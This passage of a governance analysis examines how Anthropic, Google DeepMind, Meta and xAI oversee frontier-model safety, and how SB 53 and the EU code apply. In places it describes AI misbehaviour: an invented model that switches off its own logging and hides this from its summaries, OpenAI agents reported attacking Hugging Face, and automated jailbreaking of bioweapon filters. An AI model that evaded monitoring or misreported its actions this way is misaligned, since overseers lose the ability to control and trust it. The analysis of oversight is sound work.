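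The directors and trustees see a report only after the two executives have approved it, unless Anthropic's case relies heavily on comparisons with other developers.

Anthropic may redact a report to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from attackers or protect somebody's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. The table of contents of the February report, for example, lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]" (Anthropic). Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work.

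Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now has to show them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, because it is growing and considers some of the information too sensitive to share so widely. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it may mean that fewer employees read the full text, and Anthropic relies on those who have read it to object if the public version omits something important.

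### Three goals and what became of them

Anthropic keeps a dated log of every change to the Roadmap, and its *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of goals the company has finished, changed or dropped. Outsiders can therefore compare what Anthropic planned with what it later reported.

**Finding jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find one. In February it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Its automated system attacked three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons, using the same eight questions that the outsiders had faced. Of the 24 combinations of filter and question, the system matched the best human attempt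 in one and beat it in the other 23. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

These figures are specific enough that someone could disprove them, but only with access to the attempts and the scoring method. Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and judged that the result met its goal. It plans to publish a longer account. The 24 results come from eight questions, so they are less varied than they might appear.

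**Working on isolated networks.** Anthropic wanted to know how it would work day to day under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside world. In April it promised to list the necessary components and give a first analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September, saying it had shifted resources to a broader security goal. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

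In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this goal. It had built a prototype and an inventory but had not concentrated on physical security. The announcement doesn't mention a finished analysis of costs and timelines. By its own account, Anthropic missed the first date and mostly met the second. The postponement may have been a good decision, but outsiders can't judge that. The goal that received the resources is due in July 2027, and Anthropic will count it as met if it achieves "a strong majority" of a list of improvements.

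**Upholding Claude's Constitution.** The Constitution is a public document about how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. By 1 October 2026 the company aimed to do four things:

- keep the public text in line with the one it trains models on
- check a representative sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the text
- use studies of the model's internal workings when it assesses alignment
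- thoroughly test its own arguments that the model is aligned, for example with models it had deliberately misaligned

In July Anthropic changed its deadline for updating the public text from 90 days after a relevant internal update to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the updated text. If it updated the text internally on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 September, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 November. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The change is defensible because nobody uses a model trained on the new text until it is deployed, but it also gives the company more time.

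On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that the public text was up to date and that all its recent model documentation included studies of internal workings. It had tested its alignment arguments "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also checked the training data for a while, but stopped the routine checks because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

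The retired check was designed to find only problems that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result doesn't rule out problems it would overlook. Dropping a check that finds nothing can still be a good use of staff time. The retirement also left the Roadmap without a dated goal for alignment, though Anthropic says it will publish more about which goals work best there. On the same page, Anthropic describes AI that could automate the work of top research teams as plausible by early 2027.

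Some of the other goals are easy to check but hard to fail. One is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a policy proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to. In spring 2026, Anthropic met a similar pair of goals on how long it keeps customers' data. It finished an internal report three days early and announced within the promised six weeks that it would not set a new goal, but the public learned almost nothing about what the report had found.

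### One claim in the February Risk Report

In its February report, Anthropic claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. The worry is that AI that does its own research could improve faster than people can make it safe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lets readers follow the claim from the evidence to the conclusion.

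1. The model already did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.
2. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.
3. It concluded that the model was not close to fully automating AI research.
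4. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and so considered the risk low in all of them.

METR disputed the evidence or the reasoning at every step. The most cautious answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Anthropic would therefore have reported the same result even if every employee had put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk.

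Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in the original version of its review that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no".

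The survey's wording was another problem, because the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards the reassuring answer. METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, because it had found similar surveys unreliable in its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity.

The later steps had gaps too. AI might do all the programming and run all the experiments while people still chose what to study, which would not be full automation but could speed up progress enormously. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but said Anthropic should have argued for this explicitly.

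METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed.

This worked because Opus 4.6 was already public. It would not work for a model that only Anthropic's employees use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has since disclosed such a model, called Model 2, which it has no plans to release. For a model like this, either Anthropic's own evidence would have to be good enough or outside evaluators would need to test the model themselves.

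The five survey answers are the closest to published internal dissent in this case. Anthropic also gave METR an internal review of the report but did not publish it, and the RSP doesn't require the company to publish internal feedback. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had asked both METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team whether its redactions were appropriate. A published summary of such a team's objections would show readers which conclusions the company's own experts found hard to accept.

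METR began its review on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May, more than two months after Anthropic had announced the new reporting system. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. Anthropic had let METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. METR wants to drop the general veto in future and keep only the check for sensitive information.

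The review also seems to have had some effect. METR published a second version, expecting Anthropic to correct its account of the missing survey answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", surveying more people and wording the questions neutrally.

### The gap that the August report revealed

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, just within the six-month limit. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it still called the risk from automated research low, but with less confidence because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

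The most serious disclosure concerned the filters meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. They were therefore still off for these chats when Anthropic published the February report, and the company had not noticed.

METR could not have caught this because its review did not cover the sections on biological and chemical weapons. Even a reviewer who read an accurate description of the filters in those sections might not have suspected that they were switched off for some users. Someone would have to inspect the systems to find that out, which is closer to an internal auditor's work than to commenting on a document.

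The disclosure still counts in favour of the reporting system, because Anthropic revealed a mistake that embarrassed it. The blogger thezvi wrote on Don't Worry About the Vase that he had started out sceptical of Risk Reports and had been wrong. He would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but not that Anthropic would choose to reveal them all. He added that this holds only if the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

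The reports can also be out of date when they appear. Since July, they have had to cover Anthropic's models and actions only up to a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The August report used all 30 days, with a coverage date of 15 July. The company says the extra time makes thorough reports easier to produce. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

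### When an outsider must review a report

The RSP requires external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the automation of AI research is plausibly a substantial cause.

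Anthropic uses its own evidence on automated research to decide whether a model meets this definition, and therefore whether an outsider has to check its evidence. In February, the evidence it used was the survey of 16 employees.

The definition is also stricter than it may sound, because progress must reach twice its earlier peak rate, not twice the rate it would have without AI. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by at most 10 points a year, and would now improve by 5 without AI's help but improve by 12 with it. AI has more than doubled the rate, but the model doesn't qualify because progress would have to reach 20 points a year. Anthropic confirmed this reading in July. It reasoned that the trend in such a case could well continue at the same speed, and the threshold is meant to identify the point at which AI begins to improve itself dramatically faster.

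On 29 April 2026 Anthropic changed the policy so that the Trust can request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, even when these conditions are not met. The company must also get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer and brief the trustees regularly. Before this, management could largely decide whether to invite a reviewer and whom to choose.

The rules for reviewers are fairly strong. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers see everything the company can legally show them, and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. On paper, this gives them more freedom than METR had in the spring.

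The timing is less favourable, because a review can finish weeks after customers start using the model. If the two executives approve a report and send it to the board on 1 March, the reviewer must receive it by 8 March and has until about 7 April to comment. Anthropic says it will work towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. The Trust can also ask for a private review, in which case the public may never learn what the reviewer thought.

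In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that the trustees had not used their new power on the August report. He thought they should at least use it on the next one, which is due by mid-February 2027. The discovery that filters had been off for eleven months is a good reason to agree with him.

### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment applied even if competitors such as OpenAI and Google continued to train and deploy such models.

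The new policy requires a delay in two situations, both of which involve a highly capable model.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
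| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards | No specific duty to delay |

The last row describes what many people expect a race to look like, and it is the situation where the old pledge would have mattered most. Anthropic remains free to pause in that case, as it made explicit in a sentence added in April, and says it would strongly consider pausing.

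The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes to the policy. The board had to approve any change and consult the Trust, but it did not need the Trust's consent. The people the pledge was meant to restrain could therefore propose removing it, and a board that included two of the company's executives could agree. The pledge was also voluntary, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties in California.

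### Honest goals or binding promises

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

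GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. This argument is strong because employees, customers and governments plan around what a company promises. If it would abandon a promise as soon as a rival pulled ahead, they are better off knowing now than during a crisis. GovAI added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks and may now find it easier to loosen their own promises.

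*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) begins the critics' case with the people who had relied on the promise when they made important decisions. A researcher might have turned down another job in 2024 because she believed Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were inadequate. An honest announcement in 2026 helps the next applicant, but it comes two years too late for her and gives her a reason to discount whatever the company promises next.

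Critics can also argue that goals don't bind a company that sets them, grades itself on them and may revise them. Anthropic changed the RSP four times between April and July 2026, and some of the changes made it stricter, such as the Trust's new powers. But the company credits its earlier policy, under which unfinished safeguards could stop a release, with making departments work together to build its stronger safeguards against biological weapons. If Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, it explains why in the log and in the next Risk Report, which gives a busy department much less reason to help.

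Anthropic's argument about competitors justifies less flexibility than the company has given itself. Competition explains why a company might refuse to promise that it will pause even if its rivals don't, but not why it should be equally free to drop goals that rivals can't obstruct. For example, Anthropic tested its alignment arguments less thoroughly than it had planned, though no competitor prevented it from doing the planned testing.

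Research is too unpredictable for Anthropic to reasonably promise that every project will succeed by a certain date, but it could promise a modest consequence for failure. If it misses or retires a goal, the Trust could choose an outside expert to review that subject in the next Risk Report and publish the findings. This would take some staff time and perhaps embarrass the company, but it would not make Anthropic fall behind its competitors.

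## What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose about internal safety oversight

Google DeepMind has two internal councils that review safety and a separate forum that approves model releases. Meta leaves release decisions to its Chief AI Officer and a director who works under him. In 2025 xAI planned to make individual employees responsible for particular risks. Outsiders know about these arrangements mostly from the companies' own documents, because there have been far fewer leaks and resignations to check them against than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

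### Google's councils and the forum that approves releases

The older of the two councils is the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes as a "longstanding internal review group" that checks research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's general statement of how it intends to develop AI. The AGI Safety Council focuses on extreme risks from much more powerful future systems. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum, rather than either council, approves releases. It also describes a further council that includes directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

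| Body | Known members | What it considers | Its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Research, projects and collaborations | Evaluates and advises |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Extreme risks from future AI | Works with the other council; its current powers are unclear |
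| Launch Review forum | Not given | New models before launch | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term benefits and risks of AGI | Makes recommendations to the board and management |

The forum therefore matters most of the four to anyone who wants to know who can stop a model, but Google discloses the least about it. Its members may include Legg or King, or they may all be responsible for products. The directors on the AGI Futures Council are senior enough to challenge management, but their subjects include scientific projects and international standards, and Google doesn't say they review particular launches.

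### How the councils disappeared from the framework

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. One example is the ability to help attackers with major cyberattacks enough to cause such harm. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each level so that staff have time to prepare.

The February 2025 version of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) required staff to write a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the plan. It listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a company-wide Trust & Compliance Council as examples. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how well the company was carrying out the framework. On paper, the councils could do more than advise,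 although the words "such as" and "and/or" did not specify which of them would handle a particular model.

Seven months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) no longer mentioned any of the three. It assigned the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and no longer required anyone in particular to approve a response plan. Google also removed a statement that such a plan might put deployment or further development on hold until adequate protections were available.

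Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, has a new three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures". It does not identify the people responsible or describe the procedures.

The steps before the decision are much clearer. If tests show that a new model has reached the critical level for cyberattacks, staff develop safeguards, attack them to see whether they hold, estimate the remaining risk, and write a safety case. Google may release the model only after the unnamed governance function accepts the assessment. The assessors may count it in the model's favour if a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add less danger.

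*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, calls the new version of the framework a meaningful improvement overall, partly because it covers some risks before they become severe. But the post criticises the governance section, pointing out that readers still can't tell who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when teams disagree. Google also has not committed to outside review under specified conditions, whereas Anthropic has done so for its Risk Reports.

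Google could reply that its councils still exist, that a very large company need not list every committee in a public document, and that a general phrase stays accurate when committees change. This is a fair defence of leaving out people's names. It is less persuasive for job titles, which stay accurate when staff change and which OpenAI and Anthropic both publish for the executive who approves a release.

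The omission matters most to an employee who disagrees with a decision. Petra, the invented researcher, found that her model sometimes switched off the program that logged its actions. At Google, her finding would be relevant to one of the new early thresholds, which covers models able to get around basic oversight. Models that reach it need periodic assessments, which must cover risky uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. But if the governance function reads her finding and accepts the risk anyway, the framework describes no way for her to appeal, though Google may have one internally.

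The framework also limits which decisions need approval. The 2026 version requires safeguards against misuse when Google releases a model externally, but not when it develops the model further or uses it internally. For the risks of automated research and misaligned models, the rules also cover high-risk internal use, but not further development. Google does require adequate security against theft during further development. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as written, is stricter because it also requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest threshold.

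### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute about Google's safety reporting began in March 2025, when the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's tests and limitations. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The company said it considered the March version experimental and had tested it for safety before releasing it.

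In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking transparency commitments that it and other companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

"Experimental" can be a useful category for a model that a company might reasonably give to 50 outside testers before it finishes the paperwork. It is a poor description of a model that anyone can use, because the label doesn't stop a user from seeking help with a cyberattack.

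The February 2025 version of Google's framework allowed this distinction, because it required a governance body to approve a dangerous model's safety case before "general availability". The September version required approval before any external deployment. Version 3.1 lets Google skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases if the governance function accepts the risk. It defines these as small, private releases to particular groups, so an open release like the one in March 2025 would not qualify.

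This improved the rules for review but not for publication. Version 3.1 sets no deadline for publishing a safety report, so staff can finish an assessment on time and the public may still have to wait for it. On disclosure, version 3.1 says only that Google aims to tell the authorities if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

Google has since published much more about its models. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the company's new flagship in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026 and said that it would be "rolling out soon". Dragan and Popa (2026) described its safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October. This 13-day gap is not comparable with the 22-day gap in 2025, because Google had announced Argon but not yet made it generally available.

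Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers subjects including monitoring, restricted access to some abilities, and independent outside tests. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi approved of the report's 217-page length but found it frustrating to read because it often concentrated on the wrong details and gave scores without enough information to interpret them. He also accused Google of switching between two older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

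He quotes Google's statement in the shorter model card that the results of simulated attacks on Argon had "satisfied required launch thresholds". This reveals little about the launch decision. A company could truthfully say the same if its filters had to stop 95% of attacks and stopped 96%, or if they had to stop 60% and stopped 61%. Readers need to know the threshold, who set it, and whether that person could change it just before the launch.

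### Meta's two decision-makers

Meta discloses more than Google about who makes decisions. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the company's current rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April, together with a safety report on its model Muse Spark. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI.

Under this framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk review tests of a model without safeguards and rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. If the rating is high, Meta must reduce the risk to moderate before release, and a critical rating also restricts further development. After staff add safeguards, either the officer or the director can ask for more tests, demand better protections or approve the model. The framework also requires the Chief AI Officer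 to approve deployments, so the director probably can't release a model against the officer's wishes.

It is less clear whether the director can hold back a model. The officer supervises the director, and Meta doesn't explain what happens if one wants to release a model and the other wants more tests. An employee who disagrees with a supervisor about a launch is usually overruled unless the rules give the employee a veto.

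Alexandr Wang, who became Chief AI Officer in 2025, also has a commercial interest in the decision, because he took on the leadership of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the Muse models, at the same time. This arrangement concentrates authority much as OpenAI's rules do, but one level below the chief executive, who decides at OpenAI. The advantage is that outsiders know which office to hold responsible for a bad decision.

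Meta has also made a written commitment that would have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team. The Chief AI Officer must ensure that the director has enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This makes a specific office responsible, but the commitment doesn't specify amounts. If the director asks for 4,000 chips for two weeks and gets 1,000, the officer can reply that 1,000 are enough, and the framework provides no independent way to resolve the disagreement.

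Meta calls its wider system "Lines of Defense", which is similar to the three lines model that banks use. An internal governance function periodically reviews risk management and oversees compliance in the product teams, while the board oversees the company's compliance with product rules and regulations. Meta does not specify whether the governance function may overrule the Chief AI Officer on a release, and there is no requirement to tell the board when a release is disputed.

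Meta says employees will be able to report breaches of its framework confidentially or anonymously. It was still developing the detailed protocol when it published the framework, but it promises protection from retaliation and regular updates for anyone who makes a report.

Under Meta's plan, every report will reach the governance function, as well as the officer and the director, who rate and approve the models. If a tester complains that she believes the officer rated a dangerous model as moderate to avoid a delay, the officer will receive her complaint. The governance function will receive it too, which is a real safeguard, but Meta doesn't exclude the officer from a case about his own decision. Anthropic at least requires that a complaint about its Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

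In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. This is better evidence than a written policy because a delay costs money and gives rivals time. However, he was suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and a voluntary delay by Meta supported his argument. As with OpenAI's pauses, a delay that the executive in charge had opposed would be stronger evidence.

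### xAI's risk owners

In its 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI said it intended to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular danger from its Grok models. This is a sensible start, because an engineer with a concern would know whom to tell. But being responsible for a risk does not by itself give someone the authority to make decisions about it. The risk owner for cyberattacks might be able to postpone a launch, or might only take the blame if something goes wrong.

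xAI also wrote that its employees have whistleblower protections when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Reporting to an agency suits emergencies, but a researcher with an ambiguous test result needs someone inside xAI who can order a second test. She may not know whether the threat is imminent until that test is done.

### Grading companies on what they publish

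In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades each company on six subjects, including governance and accountability, using public information and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. These grades predate Google's and Meta's 2026 frameworks.

Such grades show whether a company has explained itself and put some pressure on it to do so, but they are a poor guide to which company would stop a dangerous release. Meta should gain marks for identifying its two decision-makers, even though one supervises the other and leads the people who build the models. Google should lose marks for its unnamed governance function, even if it were made up of safety experts who had blocked several launches.

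The lack of leaks is just as hard to interpret. Two companies might each overrule their safety staff ten times in a year. At the first, three researchers resign and talk to reporters. At the second, staff accept the decisions or keep quiet, perhaps because they trust their managers or fear for their careers. The public hears of three disputes at the first company and none at the second, although both overruled their staff equally often. Journalists also cover OpenAI especially closely, so a dispute there is more likely to become public.

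The record is too thin to show whether Google, Meta and xAI handle warnings well or badly. Outsiders have less reason to rely on the written procedures because they have seldom been able to watch anyone use them in a disagreement.

For each major model, the companies could publish which body approved it, on what date, and whether any member objected, without revealing anything dangerous. Meta has already promised that its safety reports will detail the internal processes used to recommend a model for deployment. Google could do the same in a page or two of its next report.

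## Laws and outside evaluators that reach inside the companies

Google, Meta and xAI can largely decide how much to explain about who can stop a release, but the law gives them and their competitors less choice about some other internal arrangements. A California statute requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff and to share the reports with their directors. A European code calls for companies to give the people who manage a model's risks enough staff, money and compute. Anthropic has also let outside researchers work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI has agreed to a more limited version of this arrangement. These measures are better at exposing broken rules than at helping a safety team whose managers have given it too few resources.

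### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

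The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

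| What a large developer must do | How often, or how soon |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, including its internal governance practices, and follow it | Review it every year; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
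| Tell an employee who reports a danger anonymously how the investigation is going | Every month |
| Share such reports, and its responses, with officers and directors | At least every quarter |
| Report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Alert a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |
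| Inform safety staff of their rights | By a permanent notice, or in writing every year |

A company that fails to publish or report what the act requires, makes a misleading statement about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It doesn't apply to the rules on the reporting channel and retaliation, which are in a separate part of the act that lets employees go to court.

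SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, which gives the framework more force than a blog post. But the law leaves the choice of governance practices to the company, which need not name the person who approves releases or give its safety staff a veto. The compliance requirement also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing than a promise of three weeks of testing before every release.

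### One report through the process

In the invented example, Petra is a researcher whose model switched off its own logging in 14 of 200 runs and left this out of its summaries. The release is nine days away. Suppose she works for a large developer in California and reports this through its anonymous channel on 4 March.

SB 53 protects her because assessing such risks is her job. Its "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed the same behaviour would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

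To use the channel, Petra must believe in good faith that her finding indicates either a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The danger is hard to argue because, although evading the developer's control is on the law's list, she can't yet explain how a model that stops its own logging would injure more than 50 people. A violation may be easier to point to. If the company promised in its framework to investigate every sign that a model is evading monitoring, and her lead has refused to rerun the test, the company may be breaking its own framework.

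The company must update Petra by early April and every month after that. It must also share her report with the officers and directors within the quarter, so they might first read it on 31 March, 18 days after customers got the model. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and doesn't require the company to delay the release until then.

If Petra accuses an officer of hiding her finding, the company no longer has to share the report with him, though the act doesn't forbid it from doing so. This is still an improvement on Meta's plan to send every report to the two people who approve its models.

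The company must also decide whether the 14 runs are a critical safety incident. The definition mostly requires actual harm, such as an injury after a loss of control. Harm isn't required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Petra gave the model an ordinary task, so her finding fits most of that description. The company is the first to judge whether the finding also shows a materially increased risk.

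Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so Petra could report one herself. But SB 53 protects her from retaliation only for what she tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, though the general whistleblower law may protect her. It doesn't cover what she tells outside evaluators either, which would matter to anyone in the position of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed.

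Suppose the company dismisses Petra in June for mishandling data. If she sues, she must show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can grant her temporary relief before the trial, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can also make the company pay her legal fees. She would be in a much stronger position than someone who could cite only a company policy.

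The definition of an incident has a gap that became obvious in July 2026. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the duty to report the attack would depend mainly on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI asked the state to go further and require stronger security and the monitoring of models during training and testing. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

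Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. OpenAI had made a similar argument about small companies when it opposed state rules in 2025. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. A legal duty to monitor would have supported the two OpenAI employees whose warning about unmonitored tests was given lower priority than the release schedule.

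### Europe's code and the question of resources

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

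Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories should define who oversees risk management, who manages each risk, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. They should divide these responsibilities among the board, the executives, the operational teams and any auditors. This is close to the three lines model, but adds a requirement that the company's management bodies oversee whether the people responsible for risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information and computing power.

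If this rule had existed in 2023, the Superalignment team could have argued that its rejected requests for compute were a matter for OpenAI's directors. It might still have lost, because the rule doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. A head of research could call 1,000 chips appropriate even if the safety team thought that was far too few.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on resources. Meta refused to sign, although it still has to obey the AI Act.

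The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The fines are for breaching the Act, and a company can comply with the Act without following the code. The Commission would therefore have a weak case if it could show only that a safety team wanted more chips, but a stronger one if the shortage had left the company unable to assess a serious risk. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the Act, and the Commission's AI Office has its own channel for such reports.

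### Illinois, New York and the White House

Illinois has added a law on audits. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties and disclose how far those parties were involved, but it doesn't require audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days.

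On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reported to independent directors would resemble the arrangement Schuett has recommended since 2022, except that he wants the audit team inside the company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

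The accord may already have had some effect. When OpenAI announced agreements with outside assessors in November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported. OpenAI did not mention a broader pledge Sam Altman made two weeks before the accord. thezvi took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating to the weaker commitment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

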